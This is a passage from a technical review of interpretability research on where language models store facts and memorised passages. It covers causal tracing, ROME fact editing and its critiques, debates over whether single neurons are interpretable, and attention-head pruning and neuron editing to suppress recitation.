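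Retrieval seems to involve more than one such selection. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to the correct answer. Suppose one mechanism adds 3 to the logit of everything associated with the Colosseum, including "Italy", "Rome" and "gladiator", while another adds 3 to every country. "Italy" gets 6 and the others get 3, which makes "Italy" about 20 times as probable as any of them, though neither mechanism could have picked it out alone. This complicates any search for the place where the model "looks up" the answer, because some of the contributions raise all countries, whether or not the question is about the Colosseum.

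### Causal tracing and fact editing

Meng and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), looked for the layers responsible with a method called causal tracing. They ran the model three times on the same prompt. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens to obscure which building the prompt was about. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state, at a particular layer and position, to its value from the first run.

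The score for that state is how much restoring it raises the probability of the correct answer. If "Italy" has a probability of 80% in the normal run, 5% with noise and 45% after the restoration, the score is 40 percentage points. Causal tracing is therefore a form of denoising, with noise in place of a second prompt.

Two regions had high scores. One was the late layers at the final position, which is expected because the model outputs the answer there. The other was the early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, which fits the enrichment step. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) found a similar tendency in a two-layer toy model, where the first MLP layer scored higher than the second.

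Like other denoising results, these scores cannot establish storage. Meng and colleagues therefore tried to change facts by editing the MLP weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats an MLP layer's output matrix *W* as a table that converts a set of neuron activations into a vector for the stream. If a subject produces the activations $a_*$ and the editor wants the output $v_*$, the simplest suitable change is

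$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W a_*)\, a_*^\top}{a_*^\top a_*}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $a_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. In the two-neuron example, $a_*$ is (1, 0.2), and an editor could use this formula to swap the Colosseum's scores, to 1 for Italy and 5 for France. But if the Roman Forum produces the activations (1, 0), the same edit changes its scores from 5 for Italy and 0 for France to about 1.2 and 3.8, so France now scores higher for the Forum too. The full version of ROME reduces such side effects by accounting for which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text.

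The edits worked best at the subject's last token. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, edits at layer 18 generalised best to rephrased prompts. ROME also left related facts intact, which ordinary fine-tuning often did not. On the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, fine-tuning inserted every new fact but left the model wrong on nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects. Editing late attention layers taught the model to repeat the new answer without generalising it. Meng and colleagues took the agreement between the tracing and editing results as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store facts.

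### Does tracing show where to edit?

Hase and colleagues disputed that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They pointed out that a successful edit at the traced location does not show that a stronger trace leads to a better edit, or that the location is necessary or the best one available. Testing those claims requires editing other locations too, which earlier studies had not done systematically. When Hase and colleagues compared locations, the traced layer did not predict where editing worked best, and they could rewrite a fact in layers to which tracing assigned little importance.

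The structure of the residual stream may explain this. To make the model output "France", an edit only has to add a strong enough signal for France at the subject's position before later attention heads read from it. Edits to several MLP layers can do that, including layers that contributed little to the original answer. An edit can therefore override a fact without changing the weights that store it.

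Defenders of localisation can accept this and still argue, as *Mechanistic Unlearning* does, that particular layers look facts up. Even the notes from Bau Lab, led by David Bau, one of ROME's inventors, describe factual knowledge as involving multiple layers and parameters, which a simple rank-one change may not capture. The evidence that middle MLP layers take part in recall still stands, but the objection undermines the use of a successful edit as proof of where the fact was stored.

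These edits also may not change facts at all. Niu and colleagues, in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada. If the model had learned this as a fact, it should also name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome, and give the same answer when a synonym replaces a word in the prompt. GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B both scored much lower on these tests than on the original prompts. ROME could also change grammar, making the model continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is". Niu and colleagues conclude that what ROME edits looks more like "at-times brittle patterns of token expression" than factual knowledge.

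Their result limits what anyone can learn from edits, since a change tied to particular tokens might miss other ways the model retrieves the same fact. It is weaker evidence about how the model stored the original fact. A model may have learned the capital of Canada from thousands of sentences in many forms, and an edit to one matrix could be brittle even if the original memory was not.

### An attempt to read the lookup

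In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how MLP layers might look up facts. They studied one narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. They reduced the relevant part of a pretrained model to five MLP layers. These layers took the sum of the vectors for the tokens in an athlete's name and produced a vector from which a simple linear calculation could read off the sport. On a filtered set of athletes, the five layers were right 86% of the time.

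A lookup of this kind cannot just add up a score for each name. Suppose a positive total means basketball and a negative total means baseball. If Alan Carter and Brian Dean play basketball, both their totals are positive, so the scores for Alan, Carter, Brian and Dean must add up to more than zero. If Alan Dean and Brian Carter play baseball, the same four scores must also add up to less than zero, so no set of scores can give the right sport for all four players.

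A neuron can solve this problem by responding to the combination of first name and surname. If *c* is 1 when "Alan" is present and *d* is 1 when "Carter" is present, and both are otherwise 0, then ReLU(*c* + *d* − 1) is 1 for Alan Carter and 0 for the other three. The evidence went against simple accounts of retrieval, including the simplest, in which each neuron recognises a particular name this way and adds that athlete's attributes to the stream. The team judged that it had mostly failed in its larger aim of explaining how the five layers worked. It knew the inputs, the outputs and which layers converted one into the other, but it could not describe the steps in between.

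Lookup may be unusually hard to explain because facts of this kind are arbitrary. Knowing one athlete's sport does little to help predict another's, so there may be no general rule for the intermediate neurons to express. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by constructing MLPs that store chosen facts instead of analysing trained ones. This can show how an MLP could store facts, but trained MLPs might store them differently.

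### From Dallas to Austin

A question that requires two facts makes the intermediate step easier to see. Anthropic's case study asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the attribution graph, features for Texas and features associated with naming a capital both raised the logit of "Austin", partly directly and partly through other features associated with that word. Another edge ran directly from Dallas to the Austin features, bypassing Texas. The model had evidently connected Dallas with Austin in two ways, so an edit that broke only the link from Dallas to Texas might leave the direct connection intact.

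When Arora and colleagues repeated the case study in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, their tracing method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, naming a capital and naming Austin. Some descriptions fit their group only loosely. One of the two Dallas neurons responded mainly to Houston, and one of the Austin neurons to words ending in "un".

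Arora and colleagues then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. Scaling changed the top answer for five of the six groups, but not for the group for states. Because they chose each group's factor from a range of −4 to 4, the test shows that these neurons can influence the answer, but not that each group was necessary for it.

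On a wider set of 50 questions, a single neuron in layer 23 could change the answer from the capital to the state in most cases. According to its automatically generated description, this neuron responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. It helps retrieve the capitals of many states, so its strong effect does not mean that any one capital is stored in a single neuron. The six-group account also does not cover the other 234 neurons in the traced circuit.

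### Several paths to one fact

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) separates the claim that a fact is spread across many neurons from the claim that its storage is unreadable. The *Fact Finding* result had given the impression that the first implied the second. Shone and Dunlap classify a neuron by what it contributes to the output as well as by what activates it.

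Their example comes from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose neurons are slightly more complicated than the ones in the key-value formula. Each has two sets of input weights, *g* and *u*, and its activation is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(x \cdot g)\,(x \cdot u)$$

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and the SiLU term acts as a gate. When it is close to zero, the neuron adds almost nothing. When the gate is open, the other term can make the activation positive or negative. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe the neuron as adding its activation multiplied by one fixed vector. The neuron can therefore vary the size and sign of what it adds, but not the direction.

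Neuron 2760 in layer 28 is active when a prompt asks about a password-cracking tool and when one asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John, and the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases. The two subjects seem unrelated from the inputs alone, and an earlier automatic description, based on what activates the neuron, did not mention the name.

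Shone and Dunlap interpreted outputs on a larger scale with the J-lens, a method that relates a vector in the residual stream to the words it makes the model more likely to produce. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Geva and colleagues, by contrast, could make little sense of the values in lower layers, though they used a much older model and decoded the values directly with the output matrix.

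Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off to find which ones the model needed to recall facts. They usually had to switch off many neurons before the model gave a wrong answer, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They describe recall as following several interpretable paths. For the Colosseum, one path might go through Rome and another through ancient buildings, each adding some support for the answer "Italy". This would fit the additive mechanisms described by Chughtai and colleagues and the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

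The paths a model uses to recall a fact can be readable but still hard to delete, because one path can make up for the loss of another and they can share neurons with other facts. Switching off the John neuron to erase the fact that John wrote the fourth Gospel could make the model worse at naming the password cracker John the Ripper. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap report that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

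### Can single neurons be interpreted?

Shone and Dunlap's account depends on single neurons having recognisable roles, which many researchers had doubted. In *NeuronScope* (January 2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues still described polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several distinct concepts, as widespread. The 3.6 patterns per neuron in Geva and colleagues' experiment could also be a sign of polysemanticity. Researchers often respond by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's activations as a larger set of features. But *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the model's own neurons were nearly as easy to interpret as those features.

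In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so each neuron has two. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures are preliminary, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

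In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing the real activations in a neuron's strongest range with simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

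However, random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "Colorado" may separate travel articles about Denver from unrelated passages without showing whether the neuron also responds to Utah. The simulation is more informative because it tests how strongly the neuron responds, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

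The sparsity result also looks different across a range of models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the original test, Goodfire's own model needed 7.8% of neurons to stay within the limit, but Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert included and all the neurons ranked together, the model needed 12%.

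A particular fact could still depend on a small circuit even though hundreds of thousands of neurons contribute to predicting each token, since most of them may handle grammar, style and other parts of the prediction. But with so many neurons, it is harder to claim that anyone could understand a large model's prediction by reading them one by one.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria in current use, including whether a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, whether a short description fits it and whether it plays a single causal role. A unit can meet only some of these. For example, the John neuron's inputs are not coherent if one groups them by subject, but it arguably plays a single causal role. The causal role matters more for unlearning because it determines what else the model loses when an editor changes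 the neuron.

Anthropic's and Goodfire's accounts would both be weaker if equally large sets of unrelated neurons, matched for activation strength, disrupted a fact as often as the related ones. They would also be weaker if people shown the neurons behind a fact could not pick out that fact from plausible alternatives. "Related to the Colosseum" is a loose standard, and among hundreds of neurons some will seem to meet it by chance. Evidence that weak activations, which Goodfire's sparsity test removes, carry much of what a model knows would also count against Goodfire's account.

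Rare facts would be a good place to look for such failures. testingthewaters (*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026) argues that the case for interpretable neurons depends on which prompts researchers test. A fact that matters for one token in a million has almost no effect on average loss, so a model could lose many such facts while its average loss rose by only 2.9%.

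## Which layers and attention heads take part in reciting a passage?

A recited passage has no single position to examine, unlike a fact about the Colosseum, which researchers can study at the last token of "Colosseum". Researchers have instead compared how a model processes memorised and ordinary text, or disabled parts of the model and counted the passages it could still recite. Some of these experiments point to the early layers and others to the late ones. The disagreement comes partly from differences in the kinds of text used, and partly from confusing the place where recitation is easiest to disrupt with the place where the model stores the passage.

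### Evidence for the early layers

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 13,450 passages from the Pile, the public collection it was trained on. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 passages. The researchers compared these with 12,422 passages on which the model matched at most ten tokens before its first mistake.

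For each passage, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, which measures how much a tiny change to that weight would alter the model's error. Gradients were smaller overall for memorised passages, as expected, since the model already predicts them well. But a larger share of the gradient fell in the lower layers, whereas for other passages more of it fell in the higher layers. The paper describes this result inconsistently. Its abstract describes the low-layer gradients as larger for memorised passages than for others, while the caption of its main gradient figure describes them as lower. The conclusion and the caption of a supplementary figure fit the reading given here, which is about each layer's share of the gradient rather than its absolute size.

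Head 2 in layer 1 stood out. It attended mostly to the rarest tokens in the prompt, such as "Washington" and "Subscribe" in a newsletter sign-up notice, and its attention to a token correlated at −0.97 with how common the token was in the corpus. Stoehr and colleagues speculate that the model identifies a passage by its rare words and uses them to look up the rest. However, they computed this correlation over all the passages in their sample, so the head seems to pick out rare tokens whether or not the model has memorised the text. In an appendix, they also tried activation patching, which pointed to other components.

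Rare tokens matter to recitation. When the researchers replaced prompt tokens one at a time with random ones, a single replacement could make the model get up to 45 of the 50 recited tokens wrong. In the newsletter notice, the token with this effect was "email", about 20 positions before the end of the prompt. The model usually continued with plausible text instead of the memorised words. On average, though, single replacements changed the output less for memorised passages than for others. The importance of a single token can therefore vary widely between passages. Lasy and colleagues looked for the components that start a recitation and, separately, for those that keep it going.

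Stoehr and colleagues also tested whether their gradients could guide unlearning. They trained the model to assign a lower probability to a memorised passage while keeping its predictions on other passages the same. Updating only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients removed more of the memorised text, and did less damage elsewhere, than updating all of them. Updating a random 0.1% did not work. Replacing a memorised continuation with a different one was harder than suppressing it. These results show that a few weights strongly influence recitation. But a large gradient means only that a small change to the weight has a large effect, so, as with the edits to facts, these may not be the weights that store the passage.

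An earlier experiment on idioms also points to the early layers. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, collected 814 phrases such as "make a mountain out of a molehill", whose last word is hard to guess without knowing the phrase. They filtered out idioms whose ending other models could predict from a fragment, or whose last word was close in meaning to an earlier one. A model that completed one of the remaining idioms had probably memorised it. They then used the output matrix to convert the residual stream after each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens.

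Memorised endings emerged in two phases across the layers. The correct token first rose to the top of the ranking while its probability stayed low, and then its probability rose sharply, to more than 0.6 on average. When Haviv and colleagues switched off most of the MLP neurons in up to three neighbouring layers of GPT-2 medium, the effect on the predicted word fell steeply over the first ten layers. In the upper layers, this rarely changed the word and mainly made the model less confident. They conclude that the model stores and retrieves memorised information early, although in GPT-2 large the first phase lasted until about layer 20 of 36, which is past the middle of the model.

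The late rise in confidence also occurs with text that isn't memorised. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, decoded the intermediate layers of models from six families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. The probability of the eventual token jumped in the later layers for both memorised and other sequences, but went higher for memorised ones. It is less clear whether the early effect is specific to memory, because Haviv's team disabled neurons only on memorised idioms. Switching off most neurons in the first layer changed every prediction, and that might happen with any text.

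### Disabling attention at different depths

The main evidence for the late layers comes from Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*. They bypassed the attention in one layer at a time, in six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. Simply deleting a layer's attention output made the models produce gibberish. Instead, they made every position attend only to itself, which reduces the output of each head at position *i* to

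$$h(x)_i = W_O W_V x_i$$

The head still adds something of a familiar kind to the stream, but it no longer brings information from earlier tokens.

Bypassing attention in an early layer stopped nearly all recitation, but it also lowered the models' scores on standard benchmarks to chance. A bypass in the last quarter of the layers greatly reduced recitation and had little effect on the benchmarks. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorisation. The effect was weaker in larger models.

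Their additional experiments cast doubt on that conclusion. When they bypassed a quarter of the layers at once, exact recitation fell to nearly zero whichever quarter they chose. The only difference was that the models kept more of their other abilities when they bypassed the last quarter. That difference is useful for preventing recitation, but the results indicate that recitation depends on attention at every depth.

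They also give a mathematical argument for the difference between early and late layers. In a one-layer model, they show that bypassing attention changes the output vector *v* to a new vector *v′* with

$$\lVert v' - v \rVert \le (1 + \lVert W \rVert)\, M\, (1 - \alpha) + \epsilon$$

Here *α* is the last token's attention to itself, *M* is the greatest distance between its vector and that of any other token, *W* is a linear approximation of the MLP layer, and *ε* covers the error in that approximation. If the token already attends mostly to itself, *α* is close to 1 and the bypass changes little. In a deeper model, an early change passes through more layers, each of which can amplify it. The argument makes it plausible that late changes do less harm, though upper bounds cannot guarantee it. It applies to any text, so it does not explain why the bypass would harm the recitation of memorised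 passages in particular.

One possible reason is that exact recitation requires every token to be right. Suppose a bypass leaves the model with a 98% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others. It would then recite a 50-token passage only 36% of the time, while its score on a multiple-choice benchmark might hardly change. Small effects on each word would add up over a passage, which could also reconcile the bypass results with those on idioms, where disabling upper layers seldom changed a single word.

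Chen and colleagues disabled individual heads instead of whole layers. They replaced one head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer, then measured how far the model's recitation departed from the original passage. (Their printed formula counts unchanged tokens, which would give the least important heads the highest scores, but their explanation shows they meant the reverse.) In Pythia-12B and OLMo2-13B, the heads that mattered across several kinds of text were mostly in the early and middle layers, though OLMo2 also had a number of them in later layers. This contrasts with Menta and colleagues' conclusion, but the scores cover only memorised sequences, so some of these heads may be needed to write any text at all.

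The heads that mattered most depended heavily on the kind of text. In Pythia-12B, the lists of the most important 20% of heads for two passages from the same domain had a 68% overlap, measured as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. For passages from different domains, the overlap averaged only 15%, compared with 11% for random lists. The distribution over layers was similar within a family of models, with a similarity close to 0.9 among the Pythia models, but it differed between families. StarCoder, a family trained only on code, differed most from the rest. There is evidently no standard layer for memorisation across models.

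### Guessing and recalling

Some experiments point to early layers and others to late ones, and *Guess or Recall?* tries to explain this mainly by the kind of text being recited. It divides the passages a model can recite into two classes. In the "guess" class, the prompt largely determines the continuation, for instance because the text repeats itself or follows a template. The "recall" class contains all the other passages.

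The researchers arrived at this division by training small image-recognition networks on the attention weights of Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. Each network sorted passages into the classes of a proposed scheme, and the researchers assumed that a scheme matched real differences in processing if the networks could learn it easily. They compared 54 schemes by the F1 score, which combines how many members of a class a network finds with how often it is right when it assigns a passage to that class. The lowest score for any class was 89.0% when the classes were guessed, recalled and non-memorised text, compared with 64.7% for an earlier four-class scheme that separated passages partly by how often they occurred in the training data.

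They then traced which attention weights helped the networks recognise each class. In Pythia-12B, the weights that helped identify guessed passages were mainly in the lower layers, with a peak at layer 6, where the model linked repeated stretches of text. Those that helped identify recalled passages were mainly in the last layers, where each token attended to the few tokens just before it. Identifying non-memorised text depended more on the layers in between.

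On this account, both sides were right, but about different kinds of text. Of the passages Stoehr and colleagues used, 54% were code, whose strict syntax makes much of the continuation predictable, so one would expect them to show up in the lower layers. Bypassing late attention would disrupt recalled passages while doing less harm to ordinary text. The mix of memorised text also varies between models, which might explain some of the differences between model families. Chen and colleagues classified 74% of the sequences memorised by Pythia-12B as structured text, such as code, but only 44% of those memorised by OLMo2-13B.

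The evidence for this account is indirect. The method highlights attention weights that distinguish one class from the others and subtracts what the classes share, so it could miss a layer that is essential to all three. A direct test, which the paper leaves for future work, would bypass the attention in each layer and count guessed and recalled passages separately. Idioms also fit this explanation poorly. Haviv and colleagues chose them because they are hard to guess, so they should count as recalled text and depend on the last layers, yet their endings reached the top of the ranking well before those layers. The two results may still be compatible, since the idiom experiment disabled MLP neurons and *Guess or Recall?* looked only at attention.

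### Removing hundreds of heads

If recitation involves attention at every depth, removing many heads throughout the model should disrupt it. The head-pruning experiment by Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did this in GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models. They gave each head *h* a switch controlled by a trainable number $\alpha_h$, and left all the model's own weights unchanged. Training minimised

$$\max(0,\ L_{\text{pruned}} - L_{\text{full}} - \log r) + \lambda \sum_h \sigma(\alpha_h)$$

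where the two losses are the model's average prediction errors on benchmark text with and without the pruning, and σ converts each number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term penalises pruning only if it increases perplexity, the exponential of the average error, by more than a factor of *r*. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro set *r* to 1, so they allowed no increase. The second term rewards switching heads off. Nothing in the formula refers to memorised text.

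The table shows the results with WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the benchmark. The random figures are averages over five random choices of the same number of heads. Recitation means that the model reproduces 32 tokens exactly after a 32-token prompt. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Heads kept | Perplexity: full model | Perplexity: chosen heads removed | Perplexity: random heads removed | Recited: full model | Recited: chosen heads removed | Recited: random heads removed |
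|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 471 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 628 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 650 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 |

Removing random heads also suppressed recitation, but it left the models barely able to predict text, so they would have failed to recite it anyway. The comparison is most informative for the Pythia models. Removing the chosen heads made them recite fewer sequences than removing random heads did, yet left them far better at predicting Wikipedia text. The random-pruning counts for GPT-2-XL may be unreliable, because the paper gives the same counts for a second experiment in which the model kept 642 heads.

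The second experiment selected heads using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It removed fewer heads and suppressed recitation less. GPT-2-XL still recited 1,133 sequences, and its accuracy on LAMBADA barely changed, from 61.3% to 61.5%. Random pruning reduced accuracy to 20.1%.

The pruned models may have lost more than these figures indicate. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured each one on the benchmark that had guided its pruning, and they did not test factual recall or long contexts. A model that keeps only the heads needed for Wikipedia text might well be worse overall at code or legal notices, which make up much of what models memorise. Part of the fall in recitation would then come from the model being worse at those kinds of text, whether memorised or not.

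The counts may also exaggerate how much of each passage the models lost. Pythia-2.8B still recited about 14% of its sequences, which is roughly what a model with an independent 94% chance of getting each token right would achieve on sequences of 32 tokens. A longer prompt or repeated sampling could still recover much of the memorised text, but the experiment tested neither. Because the weights are unchanged, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro describe pruning as a way to suppress recitation while the model is running, rather than as unlearning.

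### Sharp attention and confident predictions

To explain why pruning works, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro looked at how sharply the heads focus. An attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the current and earlier positions. They call a head saturated when more than 0.95 of that weight goes to one position. Because softmax is exponential, this takes only a moderate difference in scores. With ten positions, one score has to exceed the other nine by a little over 5.1. The head then copies information from that position almost unmixed, which is useful for retrieving an exact token. Theoretical work on simplified transformers had already linked saturation to the capacity to memorise.

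Saturation was more common on memorised text, by a factor of 1.40 in Pythia-2.8B and 1.76 in GPT-2-XL. It was also more common for several saturated heads to focus on the same position. If each of these heads adds support for the same next token, their contributions accumulate in the residual stream and the model becomes very confident. This would explain the large gap between the two highest logits on memorised text.

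Pruning reduced all three effects. The saturation ratios fell to 1.22 and 1.32. The smaller number of heads doesn't fully explain this, since the rate per remaining head also fell, by 30–33% on memorised text and by 7–23% on other text. On memorised text, the gap between the two highest logits shrank from 8.79 to 3.60 in Pythia-2.8B and from 7.68 to 3.86 in GPT-2-XL. On other text, it fell only slightly, from about 2.0 to 1.86 and 1.76. This is some evidence that pruning didn't simply make the models worse at everything, though a logit gap measures confidence, not accuracy.

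Agreement between heads also fell, but some of the fall may be automatic, because the measure includes only saturated heads and there were fewer of them after pruning.

The remaining heads also spread their attention more widely, although the training objective did not reward this. This is probably because removing heads changes the input to later layers, which makes their attention less certain. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro call their evidence correlational because of side effects like this. Removing hundreds of heads changed saturation, agreement and confidence together, so the experiment cannot show that saturation produces the confidence. Some other change in the model might produce both. A causal test would flatten the attention of saturated heads without removing them and check whether recitation fails. The researchers also did not examine the MLP layers, which could contain a separate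 signal for the memorised text.

### Editing what MLP neurons write

In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) edited neurons in those MLP layers. They changed a neuron's output vector (the "value" in the key-value account), but not its activation, so that the neuron makes one chosen token of the memorised passage less likely. Switching the neuron off instead would remove everything it contributes, including its part in unrelated text.

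Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 and its vector raises the score of the memorised token by 1 per unit of activation, a contribution of 2. The method requests a strong reversal, from 1 to −20. It also tries to leave the scores of all other tokens alone, and since the vector has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, it can make only a fraction *c* of the requested change. The original contribution is multiplied by

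$$1 - 21c$$

If *c* is 0.1, the contribution changes from 2 to −2.2, so the neuron now makes the token less likely. If *c* is 0.03, the contribution only falls to 0.74. The fraction depends on which token is chosen. The most effective version of the method picks positions in the passage where the predicted suppression is greatest relative to the size of the change, edits the neurons there and then reassesses the other positions.

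Hakimi's team tested this on 634 passages that OLMo-7B could continue almost exactly for 20 tokens. They counted a passage as recoverable if any of 21 attempts, using greedy decoding, beam search and sampling, came close to the original. With at most five edits per passage, 24% remained recoverable, and with 20 edits, 2% did. An earlier method called REVS, which also edits output vectors, left 32% recoverable after an average of 376 edits. Zeroing the vectors chosen by the five-edit version left 72% recoverable. Removing those neurons' contribution was therefore often not enough to prevent recovery, because other components still pushed the output towards the memorised text. The edits seem to work largely by outweighing those other components, so they are weak evidence about where the model stores the passage.

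Between 84% and 91% of the edits were in the last eight of the model's 32 layers, depending on the version of the method. These figures may overstate the role of late layers, because the method selects layers by how directly their output favours the memorised token, and earlier layers may contribute in a form that the output matrix cannot decode. REVS, which searches differently, made only 48% of its edits in those eight layers.

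The edits also affected other text. Where an edited token was the correct next word and the model had originally predicted it, five edits caused 19% of those predictions to fail, compared with 4% for REVS. With 20 edits, 53% failed. General benchmark scores barely changed after the edits for one passage, but the damage accumulated. Editing 100 passages in succession, with five edits each, raised perplexity from 16.6 to between 18 and 124, depending on the order.

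The advantage over REVS also did not hold in other models. In Llama 2 7B, 58% of passages were still recoverable after five edits, compared with 14% after REVS. In OLMo-1B, the figures were 90% and 36%. Hakimi and colleagues claim only to have suppressed the passages under the conditions they tested. When they increased the number of recovery attempts from 21 to 76 on a sample of 100 passages, the share recovered rose from 25% to 29% after five edits, and from 28% to 42% after REVS.

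## What starts a recitation, and what keeps it going?

A model can memorise a passage and still diverge from it partway through reciting it. The mechanism that starts a recitation may differ from the one that keeps it going. Lasy and colleagues looked for a circuit for each in GPT-Neo 125M, the same small model that Stoehr's team had studied.

### Finding where the model leaves the passage

Lasy and colleagues took about 16 million excerpts from the Wikipedia part of the Pile, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and kept the 4,047 excerpts whose next 50 tokens it reproduced exactly. They then shortened each prompt, so that the model had to take over earlier in the passage. After each cut they compared its output with the training text using BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. A sharp drop in the score, with a threshold of 0.3, marked the point where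 the model diverged. They chose BLEU over exact matching so that a small change of wording wouldn't count as divergence.

One example is an article on an athlete named Franz Beckert. The shortened prompt stops after a mention of the 1936 Summer Olympics. The training text continues with the list of references and the category "1907 births", but the model instead starts a biography with "Beckert was born in Berlin, Germany". Its continuation has a BLEU score of 0.02.

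### Two sets of paired prompts

The researchers used these shortened prompts to build two sets of pairs, one for starting a recitation and one for continuing it. The table shows one pair from each set, with the prompts abridged as in the paper.

| Task | Prompt | Model's next token |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Kim Woon-sung (born) is a South Korean fencer | "who" (the training text has a full stop) |
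| Decision | Seong Nak-gun (born) is a South Korean sprinter | full stop |
| Continuation | Fazalur Rehman (born) is a Pakistani field | "hockey" |
| Continuation | Fazalur Rehman (born) is a Pakistani politician | "who" |

In the decision pair, one prompt ends where the model is about to diverge from the memorised article on the fencer. The other, about the sprinter, is an excerpt that the model has not memorised, but after which it predicts a full stop, the token that comes next in the fencer's article. The researchers chose the candidate closest in meaning to the fencer prompt, as measured by the model's own embeddings. If inserting values from the sprinter prompt into the fencer prompt makes the full stop the top prediction, the edges that carried those values can supposedly start a recitation.

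The two prompts in the continuation pair share the same shortened text and differ only in the one token added to the end, which is either the token from the training text ("field") or the one the model produced ("politician"). The researchers asked which edges make the model continue along one branch instead of the other.

### The circuits

They ranked the edges with EAP-IG and searched for the smallest number of edges that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. In these experiments, a faithfulness of 1 means that patching only the circuit's edges has the same effect as swapping the whole prompt.

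The decision circuit has 141 edges, or 0.43% of the model's total. On the fencer-type prompts, the memorised token trailed the model's usual choice by only 1.36 logits on average. Patching the 141 edges put it ahead by about 4.1 logits, almost as far as swapping the whole prompt did (4.32). The continuation circuit has only 14 edges, or 0.04%, and scored at least 0.98 both for stopping the memorised continuation and for restoring it. Randomly chosen edges scored close to zero. Lasy and colleagues were sceptical of such a small circuit and suggest that it may be a critical but incomplete part of the mechanism.

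The size of the decision circuit depends heavily on how its effect is measured. The 141-edge circuit changes the gap between two tokens' logits. When the researchers instead required a circuit to raise the memorised token's own logit, they needed 1,923 or 3,769 edges, depending on the loss. They considered any circuit with more than 5% of the edges too noisy to test further. The compact circuit therefore reliably changes which of two tokens has the higher logit, which is a narrower result than retrieving a memorised passage.

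### Moving a circuit to the other task

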